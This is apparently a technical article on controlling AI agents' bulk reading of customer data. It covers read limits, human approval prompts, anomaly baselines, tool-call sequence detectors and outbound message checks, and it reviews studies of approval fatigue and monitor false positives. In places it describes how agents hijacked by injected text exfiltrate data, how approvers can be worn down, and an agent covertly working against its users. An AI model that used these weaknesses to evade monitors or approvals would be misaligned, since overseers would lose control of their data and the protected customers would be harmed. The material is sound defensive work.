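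Google offers a daily limit for each BigQuery user, although it designed the feature to control costs. Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* explains that the quota counts the data a query processes, and that BigQuery refuses any query that would exceed it. The count resets at midnight Pacific Time. Because the quota counts data processed rather than data returned, it overstates how much an agent reads when a query returns only a summary.

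Google Cloud's *Controlling your BigQuery costs* recommends starting with a quota of a few gigabytes. At 500 bytes a record, the invented company's table is one gigabyte, so a quota of three gigabytes would let each user copy it three times a day. The same page says that administrators cannot set a different per-user quota for a particular user or service account. But quotas belong to a project, so a company could run its agents in a separate project with a much lower quota. Google Cloud already recommends giving agents a separate identity so that administrators can monitor and control their access.

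Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management scores risky activity by employees and, more recently, by agents. It counts events and raises alerts. In Microsoft's example for file activity, 10 events a day have a lower effect on the risk score, 20 a medium effect and 30 a higher one. Like a query count, an event count ignores how much each file holds. The product can also compare a user's total over 30 days with that of colleagues in similar jobs.

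According to Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents*, a policy with preset thresholds automatically covers agents hosted on two Microsoft platforms, Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. For other policies, administrators have to add each agent by name, because agents do not inherit coverage from broader policies, according to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*.

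The table applies the published volume thresholds to the invented company's 2,000,000 records.

| Control | Threshold | Reads needed to cover the table if each stays within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB's server for agents | 100 documents per query | 20,000 |
| Google's BigQuery server for agents | 3,000 rows per query | 667 |
| Salesforce's default export policy | 10,000 records per export | 200 |

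All three apply to a single read. To limit the total, the operator has to add a session or daily limit.

### Before there are usage data

A company that has just installed an agent has no past usage from which to calculate percentiles. It should still enforce a daily hard limit from the first day. It can set that limit using the largest acceptable loss and the expected time to notice a theft, neither of which depends on past use.

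An operator can base the session limit on how many records the task requires. A support reply needs one customer's record. If the agent has to search by surname, each search might return ten candidates, so three searches and the final record make 31. A starting limit of 60 leaves room for a difficult case and is still far below the size of the table. The operator can make a second estimate from logs of employees doing the same work, but agents often fetch more than a person would.

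The operator can then run the session limit without enforcing it and record which sessions would have reached it. Arcjet's rate limits have a mode that only logs. Salesforce's *Get Started with Transaction Security* lists "do nothing" as a possible policy action and recommends it for testing. Microsoft's product uses the previous ten days of activity to estimate how many users would exceed a proposed threshold. In one of Microsoft's examples, about 22 users had shared at least 50 files outside the company on at least one of those days.

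A ten-day trial can easily miss the end of the month, when the largest reports run, so a trial should last at least one full month. Small companies also need longer to estimate a high percentile. The invented company has about 50 sessions above its 99.9th percentile in ten days. A shop that answers 200 emails a day would have about two, so its estimate would depend mostly on chance. The shop would do better to use the 99th percentile and add a margin.

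Any misuse during the trial period would raise the percentiles and make the limit too loose. Before enforcing the limit, someone should check that there was a legitimate reason to read so much data in each of the largest sessions.

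## What happens when a session reaches a limit

When a read would take a session past its limit, the software can respond in several ways, from shortening the answer to ending the session. Suppose a support session at the invented company has read 180 records, its soft limit, and then makes a query that matches 700 more. The table lists the possible responses, mildest first.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | What it denies a thief |
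|---|---|---|
| Return only 20 of the 700 rows | An incomplete list, and a wrong answer if nobody notices the gap | The other 680 rows, unless further calls return them |
| Return a count or summary | A narrower search to get the records | The individual records, though repeated counts can still reveal facts about one person |
| Mask sensitive columns | No telephone number when the job is to call the customer | The masked columns only |
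| Delay each record by two seconds | A wait of about 23 minutes | Speed, but not the records |
| Ask for confirmation | A wait until someone answers | All 700 records, if that person refuses |
| Block sending for the rest of the session | Someone else has to send the result | Every record not yet sent, on the routes the block covers |
| End the session | The unfinished work | Further reading, until a new session starts |

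### Smaller or slower answers

A shortened answer is risky if the agent mistakes it for the complete one. If 700 rows match and the tool returns only 20, it should therefore report both numbers. It must also refuse follow-up calls for the remaining rows, unlike MongoDB's server, which suggests making such calls.

For searches, returning only the number of matches is usually the better response. Someone who gets 700 matches when looking for one customer has searched too broadly and can add a postcode. Masking suits work that needs some columns but not others, such as checking delivery dates. It doesn't protect a password that a customer typed into a free-text field.

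A delay helps only if someone uses the extra time to investigate. With a delay of two seconds per record, copying all 2,000,000 records would take 46 days, but a thief who wanted only the records of 700 valuable customers could copy them in 23 minutes.

The refusal should also include an alternative, such as using a tool that summarises data inside the database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar approach in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An automatic reviewer blocks risky actions and instructs the agent to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user, or ends the process if no user is present. After a wrong refusal, the agent can therefore usually retry once and continue the job.

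Ending a session is more disruptive because it can leave work half done, such as 30 of 60 addresses updated. Salesforce's *Transaction Security Policies* lists this as an action a policy can take. Ending the session achieves little without a daily limit, which still applies in the next session. If the operator suspects a stolen credential, they also have to revoke it.

### Blocking sending while reading continues

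The software can let a session continue reading but take away its email tool, its web access and any shared folder it could write to. An outside attacker who has planted instructions gets nothing more, because the agent can no longer send data out. An analyst who only wants an answer on her own screen may not notice the change. But a support assistant can't finish its job without sending a reply, so its draft has to go to an employee. The block must last until the session ends, because the records stay in the agent's context. It must also cover notes or files that a later session could read and send. It can't recall anything the agent sent before reaching the limit.

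Eisenach and colleagues use a permanent block of this kind in L3M. When a step in a container plan (a list of jobs run in isolated environments) has access to private source code, neither that step nor any later one in the plan can use the network. They also describe how an agent with private data can get information from the web by sending a fixed-length message to a second agent, which has network access but no private data. If the message is always k bytes long, at most 8k bits of private information can leave this way, however much the second agent sends. This holds only if the two agents cannot communicate in any other way, including through the timing of their messages.

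*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a more selective block disrupts harmless work. The software it tests tracks which data went into each file and stops actions that would break the user's restrictions. With two small language models, the software cut the number of successful harmful runs from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 each. Completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. When the software's records of the agent's actions were incomplete and it blocked every uncertain case, only 76.7% of harmless runs finished.

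A salesman who wants to take his customer list to a competitor can get around a block on sending by copying the names from his screen. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that none of L3M's permissions cover what the model writes to its own user.

### How a step-up confirmation works

When a query would take the session past its soft limit, the tool triggers a step-up confirmation: it runs the query but holds back the result and asks a person whether to release it. Salesforce's version asks users to prove their identity, which can stop someone using a stolen password. But if injected text has misled the agent, the genuine user will still pass the check. For bulk reads, someone also has to judge whether the task needs the data.

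The user who started the session is often best placed to judge that, and can answer quickly. This works when the agent has made a mistake or followed injected text, but not when the user is the suspect, because the salesman would approve his own theft. Eisenach and colleagues apply the principle of separation of duties, under which whoever initiates an action may not also authorise it. For a large read, the request should therefore go to the data owner, such as the manager responsible for customer records, or directly to a security officer if the user is already under suspicion. The customer who writes to the shop's email assistant may be the attacker, so a member of the support staff has to decide.

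The approval request must go through a channel the agent can't use. If it arrives as an email with an approval link, an agent with access to that mailbox could open the link itself. Sending a notification in a separate app, or requiring the approver to sign in to a page, avoids this.

The approver's screen should show the following details, each taken from software the agent can't change:

| Item | Example | Source |
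|---|---|---|
| Task | "Find Mrs Petrov's order", typed by the user at 09:14 | The user's message, word for word |
| Number of records | 180 already read, 700 more requested | The read meter |
| Fields | Name, telephone number, email address | The result the tool is holding back |
| Destination | Nothing sent yet, but the session can email any address | The session's permissions and log |
| Combined effect | "This session will hold contact details for 880 customers and can email them to anyone." | A fixed template filled in from the other items |

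If the task came from a stranger's email, the screen should label the quotation as such, because an attacker may have written it.

An approval should cover one query, in one session, for a few minutes. In this case it would allow up to 700 more records, which would still count toward the daily limit. Hossain and colleagues recommend a new check if any detail of the action changes after the review. An "always allow" button would undermine these restrictions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The software should treat an unanswered request as a refusal, as L3M does by default in unattended sessions.

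### Why the agent must not write the request

An agent that is following injected text could describe reading data on 700 customers as "checking one delivery". Anthropic therefore removes the agent's explanations and tool results from what its automatic reviewer sees. Adding them back made the reviewer worse at catching actions beyond what the user had asked for. L3M, however, shows the agent's stated reason when it asks a person to decide, although Eisenach and colleagues warn that such a reason can omit where a value came from.

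An approval prompt that shows the exact command can still tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, linked 31 of them to approval prompts that didn't tell the user enough. A prompt to run a script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the text of a database query rarely shows whether it will return seven rows or 700,000.

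### What approval rates show

In its account of auto mode, the automatic reviewer it launched in March 2026, Anthropic gave the widely repeated figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It did not state how many prompts it had counted or over what period. On 7 August 2026 it gave a newer figure of 97%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings require approval for every file write and shell command, so these percentages describe programmers approving individual steps, not managers approving large reads of customer data.

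A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If two requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only those two approves 99.8%, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. An approval rate of 97% means that users refused 30 requests in 1,000, but it doesn't show whether those 30 included the dangerous ones. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, so they do not approve everything automatically.

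Anthropic tested whether people catch harmful requests by giving 1,053 paid testers sessions in which one prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code or data of their own at risk, so people protecting their own systems might do better.

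Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that was secretly working against them. Only 8.6% noticed a problem when the only warning was a notice at the start. This rose to 20% with a reminder that stayed on screen and 25% with alerts that interrupted the work. The alerts helped most when users could easily check the agent's work. They raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. People with advanced technical expertise were no better at noticing problems than others.

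Better information on the screen helps too. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
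| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each version. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, the last two versions did equally badly, and people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each.

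These results allow an estimate of how much a confirmation protects the invented company. A hijacked session can read 180 records before the confirmation and up to 720 more if someone approves. If approvers let through 86.4% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the average loss is about 802 records. The average falls to 576 at the 55.0% rate for the short description and to 354 at the 24.2% rate for the best screen. The hard limit caps the loss at 900 records even if the approver never refuses.

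### Five requests a day or fifty

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking a person more often can make a system less safe. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity. Each further request lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the software sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. Turan assumed this decline in reliability rather than measuring it in people.

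With a limit of 900 records, the invented company would have about five requests a day, and one data owner could examine each of them and call the employee when the reason isn't clear. Lowering the limit to 180 would raise the number to about 50 a day, and the owner would probably start approving requests without checking them. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of ten would be only 20% reliable by the fiftieth request.

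The company can avoid this by dividing the requests between users and the data owner. Users can confirm their own reads between the soft and hard limits. The few sessions that reach the hard limit go to the data owner, who can grant an exception. A dishonest employee can still approve reads of up to 900 records a session, but the daily limit of 2,000 also applies.

An attacker might also try to wear down the approver. Turan simulated an attack that hides one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with only 50 harmless actions. A session should therefore allow only one open request at a time, and the agent should not be able to ask again after a refusal.

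### Asking only when an action can't be undone

Most products don't limit their questions in this way. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users had little control over.

L3M lets an agent act without review if the software can undo the action or a person has limited its reach in advance. For example, the agent can edit a file because L3M keeps the old version, and it can send data to an approved address even though it can't take the data back. A second model reviews any other action and can object or suggest a safer alternative. The agent can then accept the alternative, withdraw the action or defend it. A person decides only if the two models still disagree.

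Eisenach and colleagues tested this on 37 programming tasks, reviewing only shell commands, which made up about a quarter of all tool calls. The models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed commands, so a person would have had to decide on about six in every 1,000 tool calls. Each review added a median of 8.6 seconds. The test did not measure how many attacks the reviews would catch.

The L3M rule works badly for bulk reading. Reading changes nothing, so L3M never reviews reads within the agent's permitted folders. If the agent then sends what it has read to an approved address, L3M doesn't review that either. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that approving a destination doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable.

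Auto mode allows file reads without review. When the agent queries a database, the reviewer receives the query but not the result, so it can't determine whether the query returned one row or 40,000.

The software can treat reading as reversible only while the data can't leave. Below the soft limit, the possible loss is small, so the software doesn't need to ask for approval. Above it, the software can let the session keep reading up to the hard limit but block sending, and ask for approval only if the agent tries to send something. The approver then sees the actual message and recipient instead of guessing what the agent might do with the data. But if the user could be the thief, the software has to ask for approval before it shows the records on the screen.

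## Detecting unusual reading

A fixed limit applies regardless of the time of day or the table being read. At the invented company, a support session that reads 170 payroll records at 3 a.m. stays under the soft limit of 180. The software would detect this session by comparing its reads with a baseline, which is a record of what a principal normally reads from each data source at each time of day.

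### Building a baseline

The designer starts by choosing features, which are the measurements to compare. For the shop's support assistant, they might look like this:

| Feature | Normal | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Records read in a session | 1 to 31 | 2,000 |
| Tables read | Customers and orders | Payroll, for the first time |
| Destinations | The carrier's website and customers' email addresses | A file-sharing site that no session has used before |
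| Order of tool calls | Find the customer, check the parcel, reply | Several searches in a row and no parcel check |

A feature helps only if its unusual values are rare in honest work. New email addresses don't help the shop spot misuse, because new customers write in every day. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this effect with new software on company computers. When a simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the share of malicious new programs that the detector found fell from 70% to 5%. The detector gave less weight to first-seen programs once they had become common.

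The designer then decides how to group the data. Grouping by principal, table and hour of the day gives precise comparisons but leaves few examples in each group. If Canale's software has fewer than five earlier examples from the same hour, it compares the new reading with the same principal's reading at other hours, then with that principal's reading of other tables, and then with other principals' reading of the same table.

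The grouping also determines how long training takes. Grouping by hour of the day gives one example of each hour per day, so collecting five takes five days. A monthly report takes five months to produce five examples, so the operator should enter such jobs by hand.

The software next turns each new reading into a score. Because a few very large reads distort an ordinary average, Canale's volume baselines use the logarithm of the count:

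z = (ln x − m) / s

Here x is the number of records read this hour, m is the average of the logarithms of earlier counts, and s is the standard deviation of those logarithms, which measures how much they normally vary. The software raises an alert when z passes a threshold such as 3.

Suppose one account reads about 50 customer records in most hours, with s equal to 0.5, and a backup job on the same account reads all 2,000,000 records at 2 a.m. every night. The scores depend heavily on whether each hour of the day has its own baseline.

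| Reading | Score against the same hour | Score against all hours |
|---|---|---|
| 75 records at 11 a.m. | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 records at 11 a.m. | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| 2,000,000 records at 2 a.m. (the backup) | about 0 | 4.7 |

If the baseline ignores the time of day, the nightly backup triggers a false alarm every time it runs. The baseline also misses a daytime theft of 10,000 records, because the backup makes the account's reading look so variable that 10,000 no longer stands out.

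The threshold has to allow for the number of scores being checked. If the logarithms followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of normal readings would score above 3. The invented company has 250 principals working eight hours a day, which gives 2,000 scores a day for each table and about three false alarms. Monitoring ten tables would produce nearly 30. Real counts usually have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so an operator should set the threshold by checking how many past scores would have exceeded it.

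### What is different about agents

A person's habits change gradually, but a new model or a change in the agent's instructions can shift every baseline on the same day. If the new model fetches 20 candidates per search instead of 10, every employee's agent reads more. A jump across all principals on the day of an update probably comes from the update, but a jump in only one principal's reading needs an explanation.

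The operator should record the model and the version of its instructions with every session. Before switching models, the operator can run the new one on a sample of recent tasks and build a provisional baseline from the results. The fixed limits still apply in the meantime.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, offers a little evidence on how much models differ. Zavrak trained a classifier to pick out one model's sessions from 605 harmless sessions by eight models, using only tool names, response lengths and a code derived from the arguments. The classifier did no better than guessing. But the data contained few sessions by that model. The length measure also stopped at 10,000 characters, or about 20 of the shop's customer rows, so the test could not have shown whether a model fetched whole tables.

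Shared accounts can also hide a theft. If all 5,000 of the invented company's daily sessions ran under one service account, that account would read about 125,000 records a day. A theft of 2,000 records would raise the total by 1.6%, well within normal variation. In a single session, the same theft would be more than twice the 99.9th percentile of 900 records. The baseline should therefore use the session number, the task type and the identity of the end user whenever the tool server can supply them.

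Missing identifiers also cause false alarms. When Canale removed up to 30% of the identifiers that link events to people, devices and tasks, the baselines' false alarms rose from 318 to 512 a day.

An agent with one narrow job can be easier to profile than a person, because it repeats the same few steps. But ordinary business changes affect any baseline of normal behaviour. In Canale's simulation, a new service, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised the baselines' false alarms from 317 to 393 a day.

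### Whole-table reads that the detectors missed

Canale's study is the most detailed test of such baselines against bulk reading, although it simulates people and ordinary services rather than AI agents. The simulated environment is large and modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The default version has 200 people, 23 services and 35 types of log, and produces about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups.

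The main measure is recall, the share of attacks that a detector finds, within ten false positives a day. The software sorts the alerts by score, and Canale counts the attacks found before the false positives exceed ten a day. The results below are averages over ten simulated runs of 36 hours each, with the first 12 hours of each run used for training.

| Detector | Attacks found in total | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
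|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns of known attacks | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Baselines for each person, device or service | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Several signals combined | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Combined signals, with tuned rules and links between related accounts | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Combining signals works by keeping a risk value r for each person or service. Each signal has a weight w between 0 and 1 and raises the risk according to the formula:

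new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

A signal's weight is s / (1 + f/10), where s is its strength and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal of strength 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day and 0.07 if it fires 100 times. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each raise the risk from 0 to 0.75, above the alert level of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours. The version with links also passes 40% of a signal's weight to related accounts and devices.

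Yet every detector that could work within the false-alarm limit completely missed three types of bulk theft. In two, a service read whole tables from a database, and in the third, a service copied unusual volumes of data between sites. Each theft appeared in only one log, so no other evidence could raise the estimated risk. The detectors measured volume only in other logs. These thefts resemble the Drift thefts, in which one account exported an unusual amount of data from one system.

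Canale then added baselines for the number of rows each principal reads from each table per hour, and similar baselines for copying between sites. With these in the recommended pipeline, the software found 29 of the 39 thefts. Overall recall rose from 71% to 80%. False alarms fell from 18.6 to 17.4 a day, because some alerts that had been false now included evidence of a real attack. These figures count every alert from the pipeline, not only those within the ten-a-day limit.

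Baselines that ignored the hour found 24 of the 39. They also added 0.8 false alarms a day, all on backup traffic. The breakdown by type is informative:

| Type of theft | Found by hourly baselines | Found by baselines that ignored the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-table database reads | 22 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Unusual copying between sites | 7 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Separating the baselines by hour therefore made no difference to the number of table reads found. The short runs may explain this. A 36-hour run contains each hour of the day at most twice, so the table baselines probably had to fall back on other hours. The test is stronger evidence for counting rows per principal and table than for separating the hours, but the backup example is a good reason to do both.

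Canale wrote the new baselines after seeing which thefts the detectors had missed, so the result of 29 out of 39 thefts found reflects a fix aimed at those misses. In longer runs with late data and business changes, the same baselines found 17 of 27 thefts.

### Real logs and larger companies

The simulation favours the detectors because it logs every system and links every event to the right identity. It also contains about 35 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real company would have. Even so, detectors tuned on known attacks did badly on new ones. The best pipeline's recall fell from 97% on the 16 attack types Canale had used for tuning to 30% on ten types written later.

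Canale ran the detectors on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include 169 attacks by authorised testers. Baselines found 37% of the attacks but raised 32,000 false alarms a day, because ordinary employees constantly log in to machines they have not used before. With false alarms limited to 100 a day, only one version of the software raised a correct alert, and that single alert covered 19 of the attacks. The records don't include the amount of data read, so they do not test volume baselines directly, but they do show how many harmless first-time logins a real organisation produces.

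Results were better on a synthetic set of insider cases from another research group. Baselines trained for 30 days detected 53% of the 70 insiders with at most ten false alarms a day.

Unusual reading is harder to detect in a larger organisation. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, recall at a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32% for one of the combined detectors. The computation needed per event hardly changed, but each attack was ranked against ten times as much harmless activity for the same number of places on the list of alerts.

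### Learning the order of tool calls

Some detectors learn which tools an agent normally calls, and in what order. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe one that needs only the logs of a gateway between the agent and its tools. It works in four steps:

1. The software collects normal sessions and sorts the tools into levels according to how early each appears. In a clinic's agent, it places the symptom list first, the tool that recommends a department next, and the departments' checklists last.
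2. It splits each session into short units, such as "list symptoms, recommend a department, fetch the orthopaedics checklist".
3. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that orthopaedics follows knee or arm pain.
4. For each new session, the software checks whether it has seen the units before, and a language model checks whether their conditions hold.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half of the abnormal sessions used an unfamiliar sequence of tools, and the rest used a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The system found 71% to 97% of the abnormal sessions, depending on the agent and the language model. In a separate test at a technology company, it found 132 of 140 sequences that testers had tampered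 with.

The paper gives no false-positive rates, but its precision and recall figures imply rates from about 1% to 36%. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the system found 96% of the clinic agent's abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged about 3% of normal ones.

For the purchasing agent, the system found all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences that had wrong content. For the clinic agent, it found slightly more of the familiar sequences than the unfamiliar ones with four of the five models. Bulk reading may not change the sequence, because a search that returns 40,000 customers can use the same tools in the same order as a search that returns one. A sequence detector therefore also needs a volume baseline.

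TraceAegis also never removes a learned relationship between tools. An operator who changes the agent's model should therefore retrain TraceAegis from scratch, because it would otherwise continue to accept the old model's sequences.

Zavrak's detector learns from sessions that researchers have already labelled as attacked or harmless, and classifies each new session after it ends. On the main set of 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions, the version with the fewest false positives found 93% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless sessions.

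Zavrak also compared how much different inputs contribute, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Tool names, response lengths and the code for the arguments gave 0.64, while the text of the arguments and responses gave up to 0.975. Volume may still help detect theft, because most of the attacks in this test changed the content of calls rather than the amount of data. The detector is also poorly suited to measuring volume, since it reads only the first 512 characters of each text, about one customer row, and caps its length measure at 10,000 characters.

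Such detectors can look much better than they are when the same tasks appear in both the training and test data. This overlap raised the score for the version without text from 0.64 to 0.90, because the classifier had memorised which tools went with which tasks. Buyers should ask vendors for results on tasks that were absent from training.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 100,000 agent sessions are malicious, and its detector finds 90% of malicious sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The detector raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

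The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If b is the share of sessions that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then:

share of alerts that are true = db / (db + f(1 − b))

When the number of malicious sessions stays at ten and the detection rate at 90%, the result depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. The last column assumes each alert takes ten minutes to review.

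| False-positive rate | Alerts | Share that are true | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.1% | 109 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.01% | 19 | 47% | 3 hours |
| 0.009% | 18 | 50% | 3 hours |

If the detector catches nine of the ten malicious sessions, it can wrongly flag only about nine of the 99,990 harmless ones for half its alerts to be true. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only one true alert. Canale cites Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for this problem, which security teams faced long before AI agents.

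Published results can hide the effect when the test data contains many attacks. *StepShield* (2026) evaluates a monitor that finds 95.4% of agents' rogue behaviour with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. It calculates that 60% of the monitor's alerts would be true if 8.1% of cases were rogue, as in its test data. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, as in the example above, only about one alert in 590 would be true.

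An operator should also measure the false-positive rate per task, because a detector that checks every tool call has several chances to interrupt each task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured this for detectors that look for prompt injection in tool outputs. One wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless outputs, which would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. Another flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. The second detector had flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so an operator should measure false positives on the agent's own traffic.

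Raising an alarm only when two detectors flag the same session can sharply reduce false alarms. If each detector finds 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions, and their errors are independent, requiring both flags 0.01% of harmless sessions and finds 81% of attacks. But the errors are rarely independent, because one legitimate task can trigger several detectors. For example, a new quarterly report can be unusually large, use a new table and run at an odd hour.

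### How many alerts people can review

An operator can set the alert threshold according to how many alerts its staff can review. If the invented company's security staff can examine ten false alarms a day, the false-positive rate across its 5,000 daily sessions can be at most 0.2%. With ten times as many sessions and the same staff, the limit would be 0.02%. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes the same constraint in detecting dishonest employees, where existing systems raise far more false positives than analysts can review.

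A language model could review the alerts first, but it may discard real ones. In Canale's tests, models closed about 90% of the false alarms but also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks the earlier stages had found. Attackers could make this worse by putting a plausible excuse, such as a reference to an approved repair, in text the model reads. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models investigating attacks flagged many harmless events and appeared especially sensitive to high volumes of activity. That would be a particular problem for a company that runs large legitimate reports.

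Canale got better results by restricting what the model could decide. Ordinary software sent the highest-risk alerts straight to a person, and the model could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. In three simulated runs, this cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the attacks found earlier. But in three new runs, the model discarded four attacks. A company that uses a model this way should have a person check a random sample of the alerts the model closes.

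Detection can also be too slow to stop a theft. Canale's combined detector took a median of three seconds to raise an alert when it processed events as they arrived, but 260 seconds when it processed them in five-minute batches. The main copying of Cloudflare's data took 202 seconds. To interrupt a theft, a system therefore has to compare reads against the baseline while the session is still reading, and respond automatically.

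Automatic responses also affect honest users. When Canale let the software act on the model's verdicts, it took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. An unusual score should therefore trigger something easy to reverse, such as a temporary block on sending or a request for confirmation. The baseline can also cover periods shorter than an hour, so the score rises while a fast copy is still under way and not only at the end of the hour.

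Detecting slow copying requires a different test. When Canale lengthened the risk score's half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, because unusual but harmless activity accumulated faster than evidence of attacks.

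## Checking outgoing messages for data just read

Read limits and baselines apply only to incoming data, so a session that stays within them can still send what it has read to the wrong person. Before a message, request or file leaves, an outbound check compares it with the data the session has read.

Comparing outgoing messages only with what the session has read produces far fewer chance matches than comparing them with a company-wide list. Suppose the shop has issued 40,000 six-digit order numbers. A random six-digit number has a 4% chance of being one of them, so a price list with 20 six-digit product codes has a 56% chance of containing at least one. If the session has read only 31 order numbers, the price list's chance of a match falls to 0.06%.

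### Building a register of values

The check needs a register, which is a list of the protected values a session has read. It works in five steps:

1. When a tool returns a customer's row, the tool server records each protected value, its type and the customer it belongs to.
2. The software normalises the value so that differences in format don't matter. It removes spaces and punctuation, converts letters to lower case and puts telephone numbers in one standard form.
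3. It hashes the result, which means converting it to a fixed-length code. The same value always gives the same code, so the software can compare values without keeping a second copy of the customer data.
4. When the agent tries to send something, the software picks out possible values from the outgoing text, normalises and hashes them in the same way, and looks them up in the register.
5. It decides whether to send the message, depending on which values it found, whose they are and where the message is going.

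An ordinary hash doesn't protect short values. There are only a million six-digit order numbers, so anyone who stole the register could hash them all and see which codes match. Adding a secret key that the agent can't read prevents this. At 32 bytes per code, a register covering five fields from each of 900 records takes up only 144 kilobytes.

Some values are too short or too common to register on their own, because a first name or an order quantity of 3 would match a large share of ordinary messages. The software can register such values in combination, for example a surname and a date of birth, and look for both in the same message.

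If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the register entries have to last as long as the notes do. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a user's private budget in one session and reveals it to a different user in a later one, because the figures were in its long-term memory. The paper recommends marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and keeping the marks across sessions. A tool that saves notes can do this by storing the relevant register entries with each note and loading them whenever a later session reads the note.

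### Covering every way out

A check on email alone leaves other routes open. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) catalogues the tools through which data can leave in widely used agent frameworks, including tools that make web requests, upload to cloud storage, write files and run code. Each channel needs its own definition of a recipient:

| Channel | What to scan | Who counts as the recipient |
|---|---|---|
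| Email | Subject, body, quoted earlier messages and attachments | Every address, including blind copies |
| Web request or search | The full web address, the search terms and any data sent with them | Whoever runs the site |
| File | The name and contents | Everyone who can open the folder |
| Public comment | The text | Anyone |
| Message to another agent | The text and any attached data | Everyone that agent can send to |

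This check also needs the network block that stops the agent's own programs from bypassing the read meter, because those programs can send data without a tool call.

The software should scan the final version of a message, including any attachments and quoted text the mail tool has added. If it cannot read an attachment because the file is encrypted or damaged, and the agent has read protected data during the session, the software should hold the message for an employee to review.

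### One order number or forty

A match alone doesn't mean something is wrong. The shop's assistant has to include the customer's order number in its reply, so a check that blocked every registered value would block that reply too. The shop can instead set a rule for each type of value. For example, an order number may go to the email address on file for the customer who placed the order, to the carrier, or to the shop's own returns team.

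| Outgoing message | Order numbers found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a customer about her late parcel | 1, her own | Send |
| Request to the carrier about that parcel | 1 | Send |
| Reply that contains another customer's order number | 1, someone else's | Hold for an employee |
| List sent to one outside address | 40, from 40 customers | Block, and stop the session from sending anything else |
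| The same list sent to the returns team | 40, from 40 customers | Send and log |

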